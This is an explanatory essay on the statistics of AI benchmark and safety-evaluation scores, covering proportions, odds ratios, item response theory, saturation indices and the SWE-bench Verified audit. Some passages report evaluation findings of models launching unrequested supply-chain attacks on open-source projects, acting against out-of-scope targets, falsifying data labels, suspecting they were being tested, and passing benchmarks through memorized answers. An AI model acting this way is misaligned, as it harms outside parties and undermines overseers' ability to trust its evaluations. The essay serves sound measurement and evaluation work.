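If a score is a simple proportion of n cases, it must equal a whole number divided by n. Nick Brown and James Heathers based the GRIM test on this fact. The test checks whether a published average of whole-number data is possible given the sample size, so outsiders can use it without the underlying data.

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which has had 43 problems since Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026. No whole number of problems out of 43 rounds to 97.6%, since 42 of 43 is 97.7% and 41 of 43 is 95.3%. However, 41 of 42 is 97.6%, so a reader might conclude that somebody dropped a problem.

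According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch has made two of the 43 problems public and calculates scores on the other 41 unless it says otherwise. Solving 40 of those 41 gives a score of 97.6%.

Other scores in OpenAI's table support this. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each have 87.8% (36 of 41), and Claude Opus 5 has 73.2% (30 of 41). Neither percentage is possible with 42 or 43 problems. The exception is GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0%, which fits none of the three denominators. The nearest possible score out of 41 is 34, or 82.9%. The difference of a tenth of a point is harmless, and this check can't establish whether it comes from rounding or a different scoring method.

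Astra therefore missed one problem. The Wilson interval for 40 of 41 is 87.4% to 99.6%, while the normal approximation runs up to 102.3%.

The check is of little use when n is large, because a percentage with one decimal place has only about a thousand possible values. It also fails for scores that include partial credit. Averaging over several runs, as probably happened with GPT-5's 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, multiplies the number of possible scores.

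The same arithmetic can suggest how large a test was. OpenAI reports rates of 0.29% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.00% for Astra on an internal test of whether models circumvent restrictions. If these are simple percentages of test cases, the smallest test that can produce 0.29% has 339 cases and one failure. On a test of that size, the two models would differ by one case, and Astra's true rate could be as high as 0.9%.

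Under the SAMPL guidelines on statistics in biomedical journals, authors should give the numerator and denominator for every percentage, so readers don't have to work them out. The CONSORT 2025 checklist includes the numbers of patients and a measure of precision, such as a 95% confidence interval, for each estimated effect. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a post about the earlier 48-problem version, comes close to this practice. It reports that GPT-5 Pro solved "six problems (13%)" in one run and eight (17%) across two. In the same style, the first Mythos Preview result would read "3 of 10 attempts (30%, 95% interval 11% to 60%)".

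## Comparing two rates: points, ratios and odds

Suppose a new version of a coding model raises the success rate from 90% (p₀) to 95% (p₁). Even if the two rates have matching denominators and are based on plenty of cases, there are five common ways to express the change.

| Measure | Formula | From 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | p₁ − p₀ | 5 points |
| Ratio of rates | p₁ / p₀ | 1.056, or 5.6% more successes |
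| Relative reduction in failures | 1 − (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) | 50% |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 19 / 9 = 2.1 |
| Change in log-odds | natural logarithm of the odds ratio | 0.75 |

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A model with a 90% success rate succeeds nine times for every failure, so its odds are 9. At 95%, the odds are 19.

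When a success rate rises from 90% to 95%, failures fall by half and successes rise by 5.6%. Both descriptions are correct, but the first makes the gain sound much larger. "A 5% improvement" is worse than either, because starting from 90% it could mean a rise of five percentage points, to 95%, or a relative rise of 5%, to 94.5%.

The ratio of two rates depends on whether one counts successes or failures. When a success rate rises from 90% to 95%, the ratio is 1.056 for successes and 0.5 for failures. Switching from successes to failures only inverts the odds ratio, from 19/9 to 9/19, so the change in log-odds keeps its size and switches sign. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads) rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The share of attacks resisted rose by only 3.7%, while the share that succeeded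 fell by 94%, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

### An unrequested attack in a simulated test

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that AISI built after several real incidents. The models worked on difficult cybersecurity exercises with a stated target. Internet access seemed to be on by accident, and in most scenarios the model started from a summary of earlier failed attempts. Other AI models simulated every tool and website, and AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. AISI ran each scenario five times. The numerator is the number of runs in which the model tried, without being asked, to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project.

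Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The difference is 22.9 percentage points, or about 23 more such runs in every hundred. Astra's rate is 29.2 / 6.3 = 4.6 times Sol's. Astra's odds are 0.292 / 0.708 = 0.412 and Sol's are 0.063 / 0.937 = 0.067, so the odds ratio is 6.1.

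People often misread an odds ratio of 6.1 as "six times as likely", but Astra was 4.6 times as likely as Sol to attempt the attack. The error is small when both rates are tiny, because the odds, p/(1 − p), then nearly equal the rate, p, but it grows as the rates rise.

None of these figures estimates how often Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary use. AISI had a model write the scenarios with guidance on which situations were likely to produce the behaviour, and Souly and colleagues believe that Astra's suspicion of being in a simulation may have driven some of it. They also call the rates lower bounds, since some runs used up their budget before reaching the last stage, but that doesn't make 4.6 a lower bound on the ratio. If Sol's runs ended early more often than Astra's, the ratio without a budget limit would be smaller. Models can differ in how often their runs end early. *Alignment Investigation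 of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports similar simulated exercises with more models, in which Claude Opus 4.8 frequently hit the limit on how much text it could process, so its rates might have been higher in longer runs.

Clearer instructions sharply reduced actions against out-of-scope targets, but the size of the reduction depends on the measure. The system card gives AISI's counts from an earlier round of this testing. Astra acted against out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The rate fell by 11.6 percentage points, or by a factor of 30. For their later report, Souly and colleagues added one line about scope to the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early testing. The count fell from 26 of 50 (52%) to 4 of 49 (8.2%), which is a larger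 drop in percentage points (43.8) but a smaller one as a ratio (a factor of about six).

The clarification had nearly four times as much effect in the second comparison when measured in points, but about a fifth as much when measured as a ratio. The rate in the first comparison started at 12%, so it could not have fallen by more than 12 points.

### Choosing a measure

A reader who wants to know how many more or fewer events to expect needs the difference in percentage points. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past work, had each model produce a new final turn for every task, and used an AI monitor to flag misbehaviour. Sol received 73 flags at the second-highest severity level or above (0.135%) and Astra received 34 (0.063%). That difference of 0.072 percentage points would mean about 720 fewer flags for Astra over a million such tasks.

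Medicine uses the number needed to treat for this purpose. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* defines it as the inverse of the difference in risk. For these flags it is 54,218 / 39, so OpenAI would avoid one flag for every 1,390 tasks it moved from Sol to Astra.

The difference has another advantage when the numerator comes from an imperfect detector. Suppose 20 of each model's flags were false alarms, leaving 53 real cases for Sol and 14 for Astra. The difference is still 39, because the false alarms cancel out. But equal numbers of false alarms always pull a ratio towards 1, so the relative reduction is 53% for flags and 74% for real cases.

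A ratio is more useful than a point difference for comparing methods when the test is much harsher than ordinary use. If a safeguard prevents half of the bad outcomes in a test where 20% of runs go wrong, it might also prevent half of those in a product where 0.2% go wrong. The 10-point difference can't carry over, because the product's rate is only 0.2% to begin with. *A methodological survey* cites evidence that relative measures of medical effects are, on average, more consistent than absolute ones.

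That is an average, and it may not hold in a particular case. OpenAI also tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and opportunities for harm, such as unauthorised payments. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions about when the model must ask the user before acting.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
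| Bad outcomes without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 15.4 points | 5.5 |
| Bad outcomes with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0 points | 2.7 |

The policy prevented 57% of Sol's bad outcomes but only 12% of Astra's, perhaps because Astra already asked permission in most of the cases the policy covers. Users get the policy by default, so a customer who relied on the ratio of 5.5 would overstate Astra's advantage by a factor of two.

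Log-odds instead describe a change in a model's underlying tendency to succeed across tasks of varying difficulty. Many statistical models assume that an improvement adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task. Under that assumption, an improvement that takes a 90% task to 95% also takes a 50% task to 68% and a 10% task to 19%. The gains are 5, 18 and 9 percentage points, but the odds ratio is 2.1 each time, so this ratio summarises the improvement on the whole test if the assumption holds.

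The odds ratio has to be calculated from the individual tasks, not from the overall rates. Suppose the success rate rises from 90% to 95% on half of a test's tasks and from 10% to 19% on the other half. The odds ratio is 2.1 for every task, but the overall rate rises from 50% to 57%, which gives an odds ratio of only 1.3. Differences in points don't have this problem, because the overall gain of 7 points is the average of 5 and 9.

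### When the smaller rate is close to zero

The thirtyfold fall in AISI's earlier counts depends on two runs. If Astra had misbehaved in one of the 500 runs instead, the fall would have been sixtyfold, and if it had done so in three, twentyfold. The difference would have changed only from 11.6 points to 11.8 or 11.4. Even if all the runs were independent, an approximate 95% confidence interval would be about 7 to 120 for the ratio and roughly 9 to 15 points for the difference. The sixfold fall in the ten selected scenarios has an interval of about 2 to 17. The intervals for the two ratios overlap, so these data don't establish that the clarification worked better, in relative terms, on the full set of scenarios.

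Rounding alone can change a ratio noticeably. Souly and colleagues give the supply-chain rates in their text as 29% and 6%, which yields a ratio of 4.8 instead of 4.6. A published rate of 0.1% could have been rounded from anything between 0.05% and 0.15%, so any ratio with that rate as its denominator is uncertain by a factor of three, even before accounting for sampling error.

When one of two rates is very low, more runs make their ratio easier to estimate. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra and Sol a simulated research task in which a model could falsify data labels. Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs (36%) and Astra in 17 of 10,000 (0.17%), a ratio of 212. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification, which would make the ratio undefined, and a 14% chance of seeing exactly one case, which would give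 a ratio of 36. With 17 cases the ratio is at least a usable estimate, though Apollo doesn't regard the low rate as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because Astra's reasoning so often included statements that it was being tested.

A ratio of two rates is undefined when the rate in the denominator is zero. OpenAI reports that, when faced with very difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. The difference is 48 percentage points, but the ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's and the corresponding odds ratio both require dividing by zero. The logarithm of Astra's odds is minus infinity.

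When one count is zero, a common fix is to add half a case to every count, but the resulting odds ratio depends heavily on the size of the test. It is about 93 for 24 of 50 against 0 of 50, and about 920 for 240 of 500 against 0 of 500, although the percentages are identical. Giving the difference and an upper limit for the zero rate is more informative. With 500 runs, that limit would be 0.6%, so Sol's observed rate would be at least 80 times Astra's plausible maximum.

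### How readers judge relative figures

A small difference can look large when a writer gives only the relative change, a problem medical researchers have studied for decades. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* explains that a 50% reduction in risk can mean a fall from 10% to 5% or from 2% to 1%. It adds that health professionals, like laypeople, find a reduction larger and more convincing when it is given in relative terms.

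In one experiment, researchers asked general practitioners to imagine being a 55-year-old woman and say whether they would take a drug. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* reports that 68% (90 of 132) said yes when told the drug would cut her ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%. Only 18% (25 of 136) said yes when the same effect was described as raising her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. A second example with a higher-risk patient produced a similar split, 86% against 16%.

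One group in the experiment read about a relative fall in deaths and the other about an absolute rise in survival, so some of the 50-point gap may come from the switch between death and survival. But *A methodological survey* describes the same tendency when every version is about deaths. Clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug described as halving the risk of dying than one described as lowering it from 2% to 1%, or as preventing one death for every 100 patients who take it.

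*A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* objects that a relative risk does not indicate how large the risk is. Its example is breast screening, which sounds very effective when described as cutting breast cancer deaths by 25%, and less so when described as preventing one death per 1,000 women. Together, those figures imply a fall from four deaths per 1,000 women to three.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but leaves the rates to the system card. Flags fell from 0.135% of tasks to 0.063%, but the headline would also fit a fall from 40% to 20%. It also omits the uncertainty. If the flags were independent events, the 95% interval for the relative reduction would run from about 30% to about 69%.

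Publishing only the absolute difference would also hide how large the relative change is. A fall of 0.072 points removes more than half of the serious flags, which a company that runs millions of tasks will notice, but the figure looks negligible on its own. Readers can work out the absolute and relative differences from the two original rates, which may also be easier to understand. According to *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, a systematic review found that people judged a treatment's effect more accurately from the percentages with and without it than from the relative reduction, when they also had the baseline risk.

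## Why scores stop moving near the top

A given gain in log-odds adds fewer percentage points near 100% than in the middle of the scale. This matters because, in a standard model of testing, the chance *p* of solving a task depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability *a* and the task's difficulty *d*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Here e is about 2.718, and a − d is the log-odds of success. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. This logistic curve gets ever closer to 0% and 100% without reaching either. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0099 at 99%, so the same small gain in ability raises the score about 25 times as much in the middle as near the top. A gain of one whole unit of log-odds has these effects:

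| Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 points |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 points |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 points |

Suppose models start at 50% and their log-odds of answering correctly rise by exactly one each year. Their scores over the next five years are 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. On a chart of these scores, progress seems to be stopping, although it is steady. A real slowdown would also flatten the chart, so the scores alone can't show which has happened.

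### Tasks that every model solves

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, fits this curve to many test-takers' results on many tasks and estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. It also measures how much one task helps separate two test-takers of similar ability. If their abilities differ by a small amount δ, their chances of success differ by the slope times δ, or p(1 − p)δ. A single pass-or-fail result has variance p(1 − p). Squaring the difference and dividing by the variance gives p(1 − p)δ², so statisticians say the task carries p(1 − p) units of information.

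If p is the model's chance of solving a task, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a task it solves half the time and 0.0099 for one it solves 99% of the time. Summed over tasks, a hundred of the easier ones give about the same total as four of the harder ones.

In the extreme case, every model solves a task, and its best-fitting difficulty is infinitely low. Success is then certain for every model, so the task provides no information. For this reason, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) leaves out tasks that every model solved or every model failed. Such tasks still affect the published percentage. Suppose two models solve 40 and 60 of 100 hard tasks. Adding 900 tasks that both models always solve raises their scores from 40% and 60% to 94% and 96%. The better model is still 20 tasks ahead, but the gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 2.

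Many versions of the theory also give each task a steepness *b*, which multiplies a − d in the formula and changes the information to b²p(1 − p). A steep task separates models sharply if its difficulty is close to their ability. When the two are equal, a task with b = 2 gives 1.0 units of information, compared with 0.25 for a task with b = 1. But for a model three units above the task's difficulty, the steeper task gives only 0.010 units, compared with 0.045, because the model has almost no chance of failing it.

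Real benchmarks contain many tasks that are of little use for ranking models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) calculated how much information each item provides about a model of median ability. In three of its benchmarks (AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio), a small number of steep items provided most of the information, and the vast majority provided little. Information was spread more evenly in a fourth, SimpleSafety. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that items provided the least information about the weakest and strongest models, but that the usual calculation exaggerates this problem by treating each item's estimated difficulty as exact. Averaging over the plausible difficulties largely prevents the calculated information from falling to zero.

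### Joining easy and hard tests on one scale

A benchmark hard enough to separate the best models gives the weak ones scores near zero, so no single test can track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the logistic curve to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

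In Epoch's formula for benchmark scores, C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a shallow slope. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, an earlier puzzle benchmark in the series that led to ARC-AGI-3. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. To go from scoring 20% to scoring 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. By the same formula, a model with an ECI score of 167 should score about 99% on ARC-AGI but only about 85% on WeirdML, so WeirdML could still distinguish it from a better model.

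The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Few models have taken all the tests, so the method depends on overlaps. These examples come from an earlier version of the index, in Epoch AI's *interpreting eci*:

| Model | ECI | GSM8K (school mathematics) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
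| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 126 | 91% | 7% | – |
| o4-mini (high) | 144 | – | 82% | 17% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

GPT-5 and Llama 2-7B have no test in common here, but each shares one with GPT-4. GPT-4 did far better than Llama 2-7B on the school problems and far worse than GPT-5 on the competition problems.

Only five models in that dataset have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and they connect the two benchmarks only weakly. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. The curves are nearly flat at those scores, so a small error in a score means a large error in estimated capability. The index therefore has to rely on other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty to place these two.

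Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for random guessing and known errors in the tests. The method could not place a model that scored 99% on everything, because it would be too good for the scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they warn of the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Most models score so low on the newest benchmarks that the fit probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

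A shortage of hard tests has already affected one estimate of the pace of AI progress. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made its score more uncertain. Anthropic used such scores to test whether progress had sped up, and its estimates ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier rate, depending on which model marked the start of the new trend.

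An ECI score has no natural unit and no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. Epoch's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. This depends heavily on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. If Epoch stretched the upper part of the scale and changed the shape of the curves to match, the predicted benchmark scores would be the same, so the order of the models is much better supported than the spacing between them.

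There is some outside evidence that the spacing is useful. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. Repeating that check on the current index would provide weaker evidence, because Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the index's benchmarks.

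One number also can't describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Basic item response models have the same limitation. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that they assume a model with higher overall ability is more likely to succeed on every item.

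The choice of benchmarks also matters. The original method used average scores instead of results on individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any data.

### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, is the most systematic study of the problem. It distinguishes saturation, as defined earlier, from stagnation, in which the top models are statistically indistinguishable but score well below the benchmark's ceiling. Stagnation can end when somebody invents a better kind of model. Slides about the paper (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example.

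Reaching human level is not part of the definition of saturation, since models may pass that level and still differ measurably. Saturation is not necessarily bad, because on a sound test it may mean that models have mastered the task.

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, and divide it by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m]

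saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Normally m would be the number of questions, *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues use √n. They call an index of 0.9 or more very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything less very low.

On an invented leaderboard for a 400-question test, the top five models score 96%, 95%, 94%, 93% and 92%. The gap between first and fifth is 4 points, and m is 20. The standard error of the gap is √[(0.0384 + 0.0736)/20], or 7.5 points. R, the gap divided by its standard error, is therefore 0.53, and the index is exp(−R²) = exp(−0.286) = 0.75, which indicates high saturation.

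Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They started with 190 that appeared in 61 reports by AI developers, filtered them for regular use, clear scoring and adequate leaderboards, then added others to cover neglected types, such as multilingual tests. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the 60, and very high for 14. The count comes from public leaderboards at a time when some had Grok 4 or GPT-5 among the leaders, so it predates the models of autumn 2026.

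They also recorded 14 properties of each benchmark. In a joint statistical analysis, age and the number of questions were most consistently associated with the index. Older benchmarks were more saturated and larger ones less so. The effect of age looks modest in the raw data. Among benchmarks released within the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant.

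Several common safeguards made no clear difference:

- Private test questions did not seem to help, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit.
- Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as those with multiple choice.
- Questions built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest.
- Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
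- Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the association was no longer significant after allowing for age.

Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. They suggest that expert writing helps, but warn that age may still distort the comparison. Benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated but also older, so the data can't separate the effect of faults from the effect of age.

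The finding about size needs more caution than the paper gives it, because the number of questions is part of the index's formula. If the scores stay the same, a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index. With ten times as many questions, the invented leaderboard's index would drop from 0.75 to about 0.41. Larger tests do separate models better, but some of the association between test size and the index is arithmetic.

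### How far the index depends on its settings

Akhtar and colleagues use √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full n, they argue, the very large tests would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated. That is a reason to moderate the effect of size, but it doesn't make √n the right amount. On the invented leaderboard, the choice decides the result:

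| Number used for m | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (full size) | 1.7 points | 2.39 | 0.003 | Very low |
| 20 (square root) | 7.5 points | 0.53 | 0.75 | High |
| 1 (size ignored) | 33.5 points | 0.12 | 0.99 | Very high |

By the ordinary calculation, the best model is 2.39 standard errors ahead of the fifth, above the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. So a test can have an index of 0.75 and still separate its top models.

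Using the full n with the same bins would cause the opposite error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored from 99.2% down to 98.2%. The index is 0.92 with √n and 0.14 with the full n, and 0.14 would count as low saturation. Yet the gap between the first and fifth models is only 1.4 standard errors, which is too small to separate them reliably. Five equally good models with independent errors would typically have a gap of about 1.6 standard errors between the highest and lowest scores by chance. That gives an index of about 0.08, which is also in the low bin.

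Akhtar and colleagues tested these choices on their own benchmarks:

| Change of setting | Benchmarks that stay in the same bin | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 48.3% | 0.92 |
| Size ignored instead of √n | 23.3% | 0.88 |
| Full n instead of √n | 18.3% | 0.92 |

They argue that the ranking is stable. Benchmarks that are more saturated than others under one setting tend to be so under the rest, and most of those that change bins move only to the next one. This supports their comparisons between types of benchmark well, since those depend mainly on the order. It doesn't support the headline count of 29, which depends on how many benchmarks are above a fixed threshold of 0.7. With the full n, only 11 of the 60 would stay in their original bins. "Nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" therefore describes the result under one setting of the index.

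Akhtar and colleagues treat the best observed score as the ceiling rather than assuming that 100% is attainable. This is sensible, since faulty questions can put the real limit lower, but it places the best model at the ceiling by definition, and the index doesn't show whether that model could score higher. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as probable stagnation, so the 29 benchmarks may include stagnated ones as well as saturated ones.

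For the same gap between models, the formula even gives a higher index to middling scores than to scores near the top, because the standard error is larger around 50%. On a test of 500 questions, a one-point gap between the first and fifth models gives an index of 0.92 if they score around 99%, but more than 0.99 if they score around 50%.

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) uses the same index to support his suggestion that writing has a lower ceiling because the best answer depends on tastes that the prompt doesn't specify. Most writing benchmarks had high saturation at scores well below the maximum, while the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks had nearly perfect top scores. His explanation is plausible, but scores would also cluster in the middle range if current models shared a weakness that later ones will overcome, and the index is highest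 in that range.

### High scores that still separate models

A score of 99% can be informative if the test is large enough. If two models score 98% and 99% on 5,000 questions, the standard error of the gap is √[(0.0196 + 0.0099)/5,000], or 0.24 points, so the models are about four standard errors apart. With 500 questions, the standard error is 0.77 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

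The gap between 98% and 99% is about the same in log-odds as the gap between 50% and 67%, but it is much harder to detect. Separating 50% from 67% by 1.96 standard errors takes about 64 questions, while separating 98% from 99% by the same margin takes about 1,130.

Only the questions that exactly one model misses help show which model is better. On the 500-question test, one model misses 10 questions and the other misses 5. If they miss 4 of the same ones, the comparison depends on just seven questions, six missed only by the weaker model and one missed only by the stronger. Two equally good models would split seven such questions at least that unevenly 12.5% of the time. With 5,000 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 60 to 10, which is far too uneven to attribute to chance.

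Safety scores are often in this range. *Section 8*, a summary of another part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of rule-breaking prompts, compared with about 99.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's failure rate was nearly three times as high, even though both scores are close to perfect. With about 600 independent prompts per model, that gap would exceed 1.96 standard errors.

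If 99% and 98% were the first and fifth scores on the 5,000-question test, Akhtar and colleagues' index would be 0.79, which counts as high saturation, even though the scores are four standard errors apart. Before concluding that a benchmark can no longer distinguish the top models, a reader should check the ordinary standard error, calculated from the full number of questions.

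## Tests whose real ceiling is not 100%

A model that never makes a mistake will score only 97% if the answer key is wrong on three questions in a hundred. Faulty questions lower the real ceiling of a test, and usually no one knows by how much. A test can also have too few hard tasks to measure a strong model.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% (the GPT-5 score that left out 23 problems) to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. Another team rechecked every problem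 an engineer had flagged.

The reviewers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems, which is 82 problems:

- In 49 of them (35.5%), the tests were too narrow. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails.
- In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide. One description covers a single fault, but the tests also check two others that the original programmers fixed at the same time.
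- The other 7 (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults.

The 59% figure applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them, so they should contain far more than their share of unfair tests. The 82 broken problems are 16.4% of the full 500. Few of the other 362 can be impossible, since o3 solved them consistently, although some of their tests may be too easy to pass.

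If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 418 of 500, or 83.6%. The apparent slowdown would then look different, because going from 74.9% to 80.9% covers 69% of the distance to a ceiling of 83.6%, compared with 24% of the distance to 100%.

### Scores above the supposed maximum

Anthropic's models have since scored well above 83.6%. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in that model's system card and 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, both averaged over five trials on all 500 problems. R&D World (2026) collected the scores of three other models from Anthropic's system cards.

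If *f* is the share of faulty problems and *b* is the share of those that a model passes anyway, the highest score it can reach is 1 − f + f × b. Turning this around gives the smallest number of flawed problems a model must have passed, even if it solved all 418 of the others:

| Model | Score | Flawed problems passed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 0 of 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 25 of 82 (30%) |
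| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | about 52 of 82 (63%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 57 of 82 (70%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | about 60 of 82 (73%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 62 of 82 (76%) |

So 83.6% was not a ceiling for these models. How did they pass so many problems with unfair tests?

Some of the problems may be less unfair than they look. OpenAI describes them as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model could still pass some of them with a good guess. For example, a programmer adding a function that gets annotations might well call it `get_annotation`. The reviewers may also have been too harsh. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems had errors, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95% if no model could pass any of them. Opus 5 scores above that range too.

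The models may also have seen the answers, because the human fixes are public. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these tasks, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes that parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it.

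OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, to elicit anything they had memorized. All three (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced details of some problems or their fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced its description and the exact fix. OpenAI also reports evidence that models are more likely to pass problems they saw in training, because training gave them information about what the tests require. It does not report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized.

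Anthropic disagrees that memorization explains the gains, at least for Mythos Preview. It had a Claude model compare each model's fix with the human one and estimate the probability of memorization from signs such as identical comments. It then excluded every problem on which any of the compared models' fixes looked memorized. At Anthropic's reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead was originally 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained. Anthropic also says Mythos Preview made similar gains on private benchmarks.

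That is good evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6, but much weaker evidence that its 93.9% score isn't inflated by memorization. Anthropic also found that when it put the suspicious problems back, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about level, which would be consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder ones. And if a model remembered only a parameter's name and wrote the rest of the fix itself, its answer might not look suspicious. Memory and good guesses probably both contributed to the score, but the published results aren't enough to determine how much each did.

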